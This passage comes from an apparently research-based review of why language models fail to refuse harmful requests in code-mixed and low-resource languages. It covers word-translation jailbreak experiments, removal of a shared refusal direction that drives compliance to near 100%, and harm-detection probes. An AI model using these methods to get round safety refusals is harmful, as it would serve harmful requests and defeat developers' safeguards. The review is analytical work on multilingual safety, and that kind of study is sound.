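Even then, the scores would not identify the layer at fault, because integrated gradients treats everything between the embeddings and the output as a single function. A harmful word could have a low score because the early layers failed to connect it with its context, or because later layers detected the harm without this affecting the output. Splitting words into tokens may also weaken signs of harm before the first layer runs.

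### Replacing a few words at a time

Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence than scoring it. To find the most toxic words in each English question, Banerjee and colleagues deleted one word at a time and measured how far an automatic toxicity rater's score fell. They then translated the most toxic words, one after another, and asked the model for a code-mixed answer. The paper gives detailed results for Mistral.

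| Prompt | Bengali | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Fully code-mixed | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| English with the most toxic word translated | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| English with the two most toxic words translated | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Translating additional toxic words made little further difference. The researchers then repeated the test with milder words, between the 20th and 60th percentile for toxicity. The share of harmful replies averaged about 0.65 across the languages whether they translated one word or five, compared with 0.72 for full code-mixing.

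Putting the harmful words in another language caused the fewest failures. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the drift account, in which models fail because harmful words lose their influence, since the change should then cause many failures. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around a harmful word matters more than the word itself. On this view, a model recognises a hateful question by how its words relate to each other, and mixing in another language disrupts those relationships.

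Another possible explanation is that the request for a mixed-language answer had already raised the failure rate to about 0.65, and translating mild words added nothing. With mild words, the rate was near 0.65 after one replacement and did not rise with four more, which would be surprising if each translated word removed some of the context. Under this explanation, translating a toxic word would lower the rate, because a model that misses the word's meaning has less harmful content to respond to. Testing the prompts with no words translated, while still requesting a mixed-language answer, would distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate were still near 0.65, the language of the reply would deserve much more attention than the language of the prompt.

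Some replies also suggest that the model simply misunderstood the prompt. In one published example, the researchers replaced the English word "fear" with its Bengali equivalent in Latin letters. The model treated the word as part of the name of a religious gathering and based its answer on that reading.

### Translating the harmful part or the rest

The Minionese results seem to conflict with those of Banerjee and colleagues. Ifebi and colleagues translated only the harmful words of each request, and models still failed often. Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The Minionese program translates every word in the harmful part of a request, while translating only the one or two most toxic words can leave other signs of harm in English. Yoruba and the other languages with the highest failure rates in Minionese also have far less training text than most of the ten languages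 Banerjee and colleagues used.

The difference in scoring rules alone could reverse the result. When a model misreads the translated phrase and writes something harmless, Minionese counts that as a failure, but Banerjee and colleagues do not.

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided each of 190 harmful requests into the part that asks for something and the part that names the harmful content. In a harmless request such as "write a guide to baking bread", the corresponding parts would be "write a guide" and "baking bread". They tested four models on versions of the same requests with one part or the other translated into Spanish or Chinese and the rest left in English. The prompts did not ask for a code-mixed answer. The table shows how many percentage points lower the refusal rate was when they translated the harmful content than when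 they translated the asking part.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 | 2.6 |

Only the Spanish result for Mistral Small 4 remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Translating the asking part of the requests into Spanish raised the model's rate of harmful answers only from 11.1% in English to 11.6%, while translating the harmful content raised it to 22.6%. The harmful part was usually longer, though, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese against 6.1 for the asking part, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the differences.

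Zhou and colleagues also checked whether Gemini had understood the prompts by separately asking it to recover both parts of each one, which it did for about 70%. Among the requests it understood in both versions, the refusal rate was still 4.6 points lower in Spanish and 6.0 points lower in Chinese when the harmful content was the translated part. Misunderstanding therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect, although each subset has only about 130 requests and the Spanish gap is no longer statistically clear.

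All these differences are much smaller than the rises that Banerjee and colleagues measured. Mistral Small 4 refused at least 73.7% of the requests in every combination of languages, and GPT-5.4-mini refused more than 97%. Newer models, different requests and the absence of any instruction to reply in mixed text may account for the gap. Mixing languages fluently throughout a sentence could also have effects that translating one phrase does not reproduce. Later experiments on mixed prompts record the model's internal activations, which are better suited to testing that possibility than refusal counts.

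### Translation as a repair

Banerjee and colleagues propose a lightweight translation-based repair that, according to their abstract, recovers roughly 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing. If that figure refers to the abstract's rise in failure rate from 9% in English to 69% with code-mixing, the repair would remove 48 of the 60 added points and leave a failure rate of about 21%, more than twice the English rate.

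Descriptions of the repair differ in emphasis. The paper's conclusion gives selective translation of high-risk words as an example. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026), a summary by three of the same researchers, describes a fix that detects saliency drift and restores the influence of safety-critical words, and gives the same figure of about 80%.

In the published Bengali example, the harmful words were already in English, so only translating the Bengali around them would help restore the context that the replacement test suggests is important. Measuring drift requires both the code-mixed prompt and an English version, but a deployed system receives only the code-mixed one. It would have to translate the prompt before it could compute the drift, and it could then give the model the translation instead.

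The repair's success also does not confirm that drift causes the failures. Safety training covers English prompts best, so translating a mixed prompt into English would help no matter where the model's processing of it had gone wrong.

Translation has a mixed record as a safeguard. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that translating a text and then classifying it works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* warns that filters based on translation often miss harmful content and sometimes misclassify text because of translation errors. These findings are compatible, since the better of two filters may still miss a lot of harmful content. Code-mixed prompts are also harder to translate, because the translator must first work out which language each word belongs to, often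 from informal spellings in Latin letters.

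## Adding and removing a refusal direction shared by many languages

If a model refuses harmful requests through the same internal direction in every language, removing that direction should stop refusals in all of them. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, though what they call a "refusal direction" is strictly a harmfulness direction.

### Finding a direction in each language

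The researchers built a dataset called PolyRefuse from the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues used. The harmful requests come from three collections, including AdvBench, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the prompts into 13 more languages, from German and Chinese to Thai and Yoruba. Every language has the same requests, so differences between languages cannot come from the choice of topics.

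As a formula, the first-token measure of refusal that Wang and colleagues use is

$$\text{refusal score}=\log\sum_{t\in R}p_t-\log\sum_{t\notin R}p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $R$ is the set of tokens that typically begin a refusal in that language, such as "I" in English and "Ich" in German. If these tokens have a combined probability of 0.8, the score is $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.4$. The score is negative when their combined probability is below one half.

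In each language, the researchers discarded harmful prompts with a negative score, then sampled 128 of the remaining harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones. They had candidate vectors for each layer and post-instruction token. After excluding any that changed the first-token probabilities too much, they chose the one whose removal lowered the refusal score most on a separate validation set. They kept 572 other harmful prompts per language for testing.

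Only some differences between harmful and harmless prompts control refusal. Removing the English vector chosen in this way cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing two other randomly picked candidates, one at a time, left refusal rates of 100% and 55%, and each removal lowered the MMLU score by more than two points. Wang and colleagues report this check only for the English vector in one model.

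### Removing the direction

Wang and colleagues removed the English vector while models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families answered the test prompts. Compliance rose substantially in every language, including those where the models had refused almost every prompt.

To test whether this result depends on English, which dominates both the training text and the safety training, the researchers repeated the test on three models with vectors computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Each vector raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the unmodified models reliably refuse harmful requests. Japanese, Korean and Russian vectors also transferred well. A vector computed only from Thai prompts can stop a model from refusing in German, which is strong evidence that refusals in the two languages depend on something they share.

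On Gemma-2-9B, removing a refusal vector computed from another language raised compliance in Yoruba from about 58% to around 90%. But vectors computed from Yoruba prompts had little effect on most other languages, although they worked somewhat better on Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

These rates count compliance, and some compliant replies are harmless. In one Korean example, Gemma agreed to write a campaign to shame people about their weight, but the campaign it wrote encouraged a positive body image. Wang and colleagues say such cases are a relatively small fraction of the compliant replies.

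### Adding the direction

The researchers also added English, German and Thai vectors, each at a single layer. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages, and to 0% in most of them on Gemma. In Yoruba, however, the English vector lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language where the concept of safety alignment does not exist. That claim is too strong for Gemma, which refused about 42% of harmful Yoruba requests before any intervention and far fewer after the refusal vector was removed. The vector may have fit Yoruba poorly, or it may have been applied too weakly for a language in which the model starts further from refusing.

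The addition test also lacks harmless prompts, so near-zero compliance does not show that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) reports results for both kinds of prompt. Strengthening an English vector in Llama-3-8B raised refusals of harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, by 81 percentage points, but the model also refused every harmless control prompt.

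### Why a vector from one language works in another

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the vectors pointing in roughly the same direction across languages. They compared each language's vector with the harmful-harmless difference vectors in the other languages, at every layer and post-instruction token. The cosine similarities were consistently high near the layer and token that the source vector came from.

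The algebra shows why that would be enough. Suppose a Thai vector and a German vector have a cosine similarity of $c$, and a German prompt scores 10 along the German vector and has a component along the Thai vector only because the two overlap. Removing the Thai vector leaves a German score of $10(1-c^2)$. If $c$ is 0.9, the score drops to 1.9. If the vectors are perpendicular, it stays at 10.

The filtering step may make the vectors look more alike than they would without it. In a language where a model often complies with harmful prompts, the filter discards those the model was not inclined to refuse and keeps those on which it behaves most as it does in English. A vector computed from all the harmful prompts might point in a different direction. All the prompts were also translated from the same English originals by the same system, so they may share features that requests from native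 speakers would lack.

The researchers plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which projects them onto the few directions along which they vary most. In English, harmful and harmless prompts formed two well-separated clusters. In other languages the clusters were closer together, and harmful prompts that the model had answered instead of refusing lay between them.

Wang and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for refused harmful prompts from the average for answered ones. They call the result a "jailbreak vector". Because it contrasts compliance with refusal, it is closer to a refusal direction in the strict sense, with the sign reversed. They tested it in German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese:

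- Subtracting it from prompts that the models had answered restored refusal in at least 75% of cases for every model and language.
- Adding it to refused prompts produced compliance in roughly 20 to 40% of cases on Qwen and Gemma. On Llama, the rate ranged from 21% in Chinese to 100% in Russian.

The difference between refused and answered prompts therefore affects behaviour. It may still reflect how harmful each request seems to the model, since some requests are milder than others and some lose force in translation. The researchers do not report the angle between this vector and the harmfulness direction, which would help distinguish the two explanations. The averages may also rest on few examples, since Gemma complied with only eight of the 572 harmful German test prompts (1.4%).

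### Does poor separation explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models fail in other languages because they separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly than in English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Its score is

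$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The overall score is the average across all prompts. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, is near 0 when they overlap, and is negative when prompts are typically closer to the other group than to their own.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
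| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score on every model, as the explanation predicts, but the other languages' scores fit it poorly. On Llama, Yoruba and Korean (0.25) both score above German, although the model complied with harmful requests far more often in those two languages than in German. Yoruba has the lowest score only on Gemma.

The researchers reply that harmful Yoruba prompts get a moderate score because they form a compact but poorly separated group. This is possible because the score depends on the ratio of the two distances. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3, the score is 0.33. Halving both distances, to 1 and 1.5, gives the same score, even though the groups are closer together.

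But the reply also weakens the original explanation. Two compact groups can be close together yet easy to tell apart, and the whole harmful group may fall below the level that triggers refusal. Aziz and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because they find that harm often remains detectable in the activations when refusal fails. The silhouette score cannot show which explanation is right, because it uses distances across the whole activation space, most of which may be unrelated to refusal.

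Later measurements fit the separation account better. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Compliance rose in nearly the same order as the scores fell, from 4.9% in English to about 90% in Tajik and Bashkir.

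Ifebi and colleagues also found that separation was worse for languages with less training text. They measured this after projecting the activations onto directions that classifiers use to detect harm, which removes much of the irrelevant variation. Separation was much worse for Swahili, which had unusually high failure rates, than for other languages with similar amounts of training text.

Separation and failure are therefore correlated in these two studies, but not consistently in Wang and colleagues' data. Yoruba's score fell from 0.29 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.09 on the 14-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and where researchers read its activations. None of the studies tested whether changing the separation changes the failures, so they don't establish that one causes the other.

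### How universal the direction is

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to safety-aligned languages and warn that it may not extend to languages with extremely little training data. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so they could not tell whether its weak transfer was typical. Ivanova's three additional languages give a better test. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B complied with after removal of a vector from each source language.

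| Source of removed vector | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian vectors transferred well to other languages. The model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests before any vector was removed, so high compliance in those languages afterward is weak evidence that the removal worked. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the gap between the original compliance rate and 100% each removal closed, and concluded that the Bashkir and Tajik vectors do not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. Removing the Bashkir vector made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

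That conclusion is somewhat too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik vector raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, closing 63% of the gap. Evidently, a vector from a language in which a model seldom refuses can still partly overlap with the shared one. Such vectors are also likely to be noisy, because the filter leaves few prompts to compute them from.

Adding the English vector also gave uneven results. It reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The partial effect in Yoruba was therefore not unique to that language. These results come from one model. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the machine translations and was least confident about the Bashkir.

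Better translations do not necessarily bring the refusal directions closer together. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili that native speakers had corrected, along with versions rewritten to suit the local culture. On Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the cosine similarity between each language's refusal direction and the English one was between −0.15 and 0.15 in every case except Swahili on Llama, where it was 0.46. Cultural rewriting made little difference.

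Oppong and colleagues conclude that the geometry of safety is mostly language-specific, but they read every model's activations at layer 16 and the last input token, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for the layer and token where each vector had the most effect. The choice of layer can affect the result. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for English, but more closely aligned with it several layers later. Oppong and colleagues also did not remove or add their directions, so they show a lack of alignment at one location but leave open whether the languages share a direction that controls refusal.

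Ifebi and colleagues likewise report large angles between languages. They trained classifiers to detect harm and compared the directions the classifiers used. The smallest angles with English were 40 to 65 degrees for languages with the most training text, and 85 to 90 degrees for those with the least. A classifier's direction can differ considerably from a difference in means, because the classifier gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each group. This result is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' near-parallel vectors.

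They also searched for up to five perpendicular directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and only the main one worked well across languages. Along that direction, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts on Qwen2.5-7B was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages. On Llama, it was 2.8 in English and 0.75 in other languages. The search favored directions that worked in other languages, so some transfer was built in. Even so, the gap was close to zero on all three models for the languages with the least text.

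Faruna reports a counter-example in Arabic, a language with far more text. Adding the English vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised refusals of harmful requests in Igala from 2% to 51%, but lowered them in Arabic from 11% to 1%. Faruna concludes that Arabic has a different geometry on every model tested. The 11% starting rate casts doubt on this, because Wang and colleagues found that the same model refused about 84% of harmful Arabic requests. Different prompts could explain part of that gap, and so could a scoring method that misses Arabic refusals. One of Faruna's tables also lists an impossible 21-point gain in Arabic on Llama-3-8B, from a starting rate of 90%.

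The evidence supports a shared direction that controls refusal in languages where a model already refuses fairly reliably. The direction has less influence in languages where the model rarely refuses, although an English vector often still has some effect. No comparable test exists for code-mixed prompts, since PolyRefuse and the datasets of Ivanova, Oppong and Faruna contain none.

### Why shared control does not locate the fault

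Removing the refusal direction can only change a model's response to prompts it would otherwise refuse. Llama complied with a few harmful German requests before any intervention. The rise in compliance to around 90% after removal shows that its refusals of the other requests depended on this direction, but it does not explain why Llama complied with those few initially.

Adding the refusal direction does act on harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, but it bypasses whatever went wrong. If all the smoke detectors in a building ring one bell, disconnecting the bell silences the alarm for every room and ringing it by hand alerts every room, but neither test shows whether a particular room's detector is broken or its wire is cut. Similarly, even if languages share a refusal direction, the model may fail to refuse a harmful Yoruba request because it misread the request, missed the harm,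 or detected the harm too weakly to refuse.

Wang and colleagues accept this limit, describing their analysis as "downstream" of the step in which the model identifies harm. They propose a defence that would separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly, but they did not build or test it. Its effect would depend on what the model has already detected in the requests it answers, and their filter excluded many of those requests when they computed the directions.

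## Whether the model recognises harm that it fails to refuse

There are three competing explanations for why a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English. The model may not represent the harm at all, for example because it cannot read the request. It may represent the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. Or it may represent the harm clearly and still not refuse.

### Three diagnoses and one threshold

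Suppose a model gives every prompt a harmfulness score and refuses any that score above 4. The table shows three harmful and three harmless prompts in English, then four ways the model could fail on the same prompts in another language.

| Case | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Missing | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
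| Weak: shifted | 1, 2, 3 | −4, −3, −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak: squeezed | 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disconnected | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the shifted case, the AUC is perfect but the model refuses nothing. Adding 4 to every score, or any other amount between 3 and 6, would restore all three refusals without making the model refuse a harmless prompt. The squeezed case has the same AUC but much less room for error. Adding 1.7 would leave one harmful prompt unrefused, while adding 2.1 would make the model refuse a harmless one.

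In the missing case, no addition helps, because it would raise refusals of harmful and harmless prompts equally. In the disconnected case, the scores are the same as in English, but the later layers do not turn them into a refusal, so raising them further may have no effect.

A high AUC therefore rules out only the case where the harm signal is missing. To tell the other cases apart, researchers need the actual scores for both kinds of prompt and an intervention that changes those scores.

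A model can recognise harm without refusing it, at least when someone has deliberately disabled refusal. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested small open models on English prompts, including versions whose refusal direction other developers had removed from the weights. Harmful intent was as easy to detect in these models' activations as in the originals', with AUCs within 0.003 of each other. It was also about as easy to detect in base models, which have had no chat or safety training. A high AUC in Yoruba would therefore show that the model represents what the prompts are about, but not that safety training had an effect in Yoruba.

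### Evidence that the harm is missing or weak

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a test of whether models understood harmful requests, in which they had to summarise each request's goal in English and label its intent. A group of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but only 10.0 to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. The other groups of models recovered 60.1 to 94.7% in those languages.

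Most of the models in studies of internal causes are relatively small, so some of their failures probably occur because they don't understand the request. Testing comprehension by having a model restate the request in English may overstate how often this happens, because a model could recognise that a request is dangerous without being able to restate it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts, as does *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* for low-resource languages. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) compared models before and after alignment training, which teaches them to refuse. They gave seven models 5,000 sentences in each of four languages, half of them toxic, and measured how far apart the toxic and non-toxic sentences were in the final layer.

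When Llama-2's activations were reduced to two dimensions, the difference between toxic and harmless sentences accounted for 0.81% of the variation in English before alignment and 61.20% afterwards. The increases were much smaller in German (26.85 percentage points), Hindi (19.98) and Chinese (10.09). In several newer models, including both versions of Gemma, alignment reduced the separation between toxic and harmless sentences in Hindi.

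These results are good evidence that alignment changes English representations most, but weaker evidence about why models fail to refuse. Verma and Bharadwaj acknowledge that they tested no low-resource language, and they used toxic sentences rather than harmful requests. Their separation scores also predict refusal poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score is higher in Hindi (0.23) than in Chinese (0.01), yet Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refuses fewer harmful requests in Hindi (67%) than in Chinese (82%).

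Chinese had the lowest silhouette score after alignment on all seven models, including Qwen2.5, which has a Chinese developer and handles the language well. The Chinese sentences themselves may have been harder to tell apart.

### Harm that stays readable when refusal fails

Aziz and colleagues tested the weak-representation view directly. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. They classed the ten languages with more than 1% each as high-resource, the seven with 0.1 to 1% as medium-resource, and the six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource. Each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. The table shows average refusal rates in percent.

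| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The true refusal rates in low-resource languages are probably somewhat lower than measured. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged which replies were refusals, and it disagreed with human annotators on 45 of 600 replies. In 32 of those 45, it labelled the reply a refusal and the annotators did not.

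On average the failure is selective, as Aziz and colleagues say, since models still answer most harmless requests, but it is not selective in every language. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse harmful requests than harmless ones.

The researchers pooled activations from the ten high-resource languages and computed a single harmfulness direction at each layer. They then removed this direction at one layer at a time while the models responded to harmful prompts in those languages. The refusal rate fell sharply only when they removed the direction from a middle layer. It fell almost to zero on Qwen (layer 15) and below 15% on Gemma (layer 20) and Llama (layer 10). On Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing one computed from English alone. On Llama, the two had about the same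 effect.

The researchers used these layers for everything that followed. This is a strength of the design, because a probe can score well at a layer that has no influence on the reply. Here, refusal depends on the direction used to measure harm, at least in the high-resource languages where they tested it.

They next scored prompts from the other 13 languages along the same direction. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and far above chance in all of them, including several where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts. A complete absence of the harm signal therefore cannot explain the failures in those languages.

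However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction back restored many refusals on Qwen, and the lower-resource groups needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rate. Aziz and colleagues also found that a cut-off chosen on high-resource languages often classified prompts badly in other languages, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples of each kind of prompt in the target language were often enough to correct the cut-off.

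This evidence fits the weak cases in the first table but does not show which one applies. If harmful and harmless scores fall by the same amount, the scores have shifted. If harmful scores fall further, the two groups have moved closer together and the model represents the difference less strongly. Aziz and colleagues emphasise the drop in harmful scores, which alone fits both explanations. They report their test of larger additions only for harmful prompts, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the model would have refused at the same strength.

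The downward shift may also be partly a result of the failure to refuse, rather than its cause. The pooled direction may mix the two signals that Zhao and colleagues separated, harmfulness and the coming refusal. If it does, harmful prompts that the model is going to answer will score lower simply because no refusal is coming.

### Probes trained separately in each language

Ifebi and colleagues studied the same question with the matched pairs in Minionese, training a separate probe for each language and layer and testing each on held-out prompts. In the languages of Tiers 1 to 3, the AUC was 0.85 or higher from the early layers onward, even where models answered many harmful requests. It was lower in Tier 4, and for Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers of all three models. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts was lowest in Guaraní, where it was near zero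 or negative at every layer.

The researchers sorted failures into three types:

- *Upstream*: the harm signal is too weak to feed refusal.
- *Downstream*: the model represents the harm, but something suppresses the refusal signal.
- *Mixed*: both signals are too weak.

Most combinations of language and layer were labelled mixed. A few in Tier 4 were labelled upstream, and none were labelled downstream. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal works once it receives enough input, and that prompts in low-resource languages provide too little. The labels depend on a refusal threshold of 0.95, a choice they do not explain.

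If refusal fails for lack of input, as this account holds, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. In the paper's own measurements, this was true only on Qwen, where the correlation across languages was 0.53. On Aya and Llama the correlations were −0.79 and −0.68, so languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal.

The search for several refusal directions is some further evidence that the fault lies in detection, since even the main direction barely separated harmful from harmless prompts in Tier 4. The other four were useless or counterproductive outside English. On Qwen, the second direction gave harmful prompts in other languages a lower average score than harmless ones, so strengthening it could reduce safety. Ifebi and colleagues infer that repairs for the lowest-resource languages must improve detection. But a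 direction derived from English could miss harm that a model represents in some other way, so the probes trained on Yoruba and Zulu are better evidence.

The plots of probe accuracy, separation and angles all use fully translated prompts, so they don't test the paper's account of code-switching or its proposal that romanisation destroys the harm signal.

### Why the two studies disagree about Yoruba

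Aziz and colleagues can detect a harm signal for Yoruba prompts, while Ifebi and colleagues find that this signal nearly vanishes. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and used Google Translate, so the difference must come from how they measured the signal.

| | Aziz and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | everyday instructions from another dataset | a harmless rewrite of each harmful prompt |
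| Source of the measure | averages over ten high-resource languages | a classifier trained on Yoruba |
| Layer | one middle layer per model | every layer, with the collapse in the late ones |
| Position | final token | last post-instruction token |

Position probably matters least. If Aziz and colleagues used the chat template when recording activations, as they did when generating replies, the two positions are the same. Probes at either position may still miss evidence of harm. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that this evidence often appears at earlier tokens in jailbreak prompts, and that a probe at the last token can no longer detect it.

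Ifebi and colleagues trained their probes on Yoruba, so the probes did not have to transfer from other languages. This should have made the task easier, but the probes did worse, which suggests that the prompts explain the difference. A probe can separate harmful requests from everyday instructions by topic or phrasing without detecting harm itself, and the pairs in Minionese remove most of those clues.

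Balani and Panda (2026) replied directly to Aziz and colleagues on this point in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, using two datasets. The easy set combined AdvBench with everyday instructions. The hard set came from XSTest, which contains harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. The table gives AUCs for some of the languages on Qwen2.5-7B.

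| Language | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya-Expanse-8B gave very similar results. Balani and Panda conclude that the harm representation itself degrades in low-resource languages and that the easy set had hidden this.

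The easy and hard sets in Balani and Panda's comparison differ in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones, and the probes read layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one. Many XSTest prompts also depend on an English double meaning that a literal translation can lose. Balani and Panda translated each prompt back into English and measured how many character sequences it shared with the original. Telugu and Vietnamese had nearly equal scores, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Generally poor translation therefore does not explain the pattern, though this measure does not show whether the one decisive word in a prompt kept its meaning.

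Tokenisation may be part of the cause. Qwen's tokeniser needs about eight tokens to encode the Telugu equivalent of one English word. Once Balani and Panda controlled for tokenisation and translation quality, resource level no longer predicted the drop reliably. With only nine languages, the effects of tokenisation and resource level are hard to separate. Hindi also had a small drop despite needing more tokens than Amharic.

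A probe can also fail on matched prompts because of how it was trained, even when the activations contain the information. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, showed this in English, where comprehension is not in doubt. Probes trained on AdvBench and everyday instructions had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on similar data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that shared a topic but differed in what the user wanted done. On one Llama model, the probe's original threshold would have blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, which showed that the information was present and that the first probes had learned to detect risky topics.

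Balani and Panda's low scores could have a similar explanation, since their probes were not trained on any low-resource prompts. The Yoruba and Zulu results in Minionese are harder to explain this way because those probes did train on the language concerned. Their scores could still have been lowered if a harmful prompt was in the test set while its harmless twin was in the training set, because the probe would have learned to classify an almost identical prompt as harmless. Schwarz avoided this by keeping both members of each pair together, but Ifebi and colleagues do not mention doing so.

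The two studies may differ because they read different layers. Aziz and colleagues read layer 15 of 28 on Qwen and layer 10 of 32 on Llama. Ifebi and colleagues saw harm detection in Yoruba and Zulu approach chance in the late layers. If harm in Yoruba is detectable in the middle layers but not in the late ones, both findings are correct, and the failure occurs after the model detects harm and before it replies. Scoring the Minionese pairs along the pooled direction at those middle layers would test this, but neither team has done it.

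The right test prompts depend on the claim. Matched pairs are necessary to show that a model has a concept of harm in Yoruba. But the failures that need explaining are mostly answers to blatant requests from AdvBench and similar collections, and a crude signal that the topic is dangerous would be enough to refuse those. If a model has this signal in Amharic and answers anyway, it is failing to use the signal, even if it could not distinguish the prompts in a subtle pair.

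### How probes can diverge while averages agree

The two studies also seem to conflict on geometry. Aziz and colleagues use one direction for all 23 languages. The Minionese probes, however, lie 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones in Tier 1 and are nearly perpendicular to them in Tier 4, and these angles change little from layer to layer.

Probes can diverge like this even when the mean directions agree, because a classifier gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each group. If $\Sigma$ describes how prompts vary within each group, the best linear classifier for bell-shaped groups has weights

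$$\mathbf{w}\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_H-\boldsymbol{\mu}_N)$$

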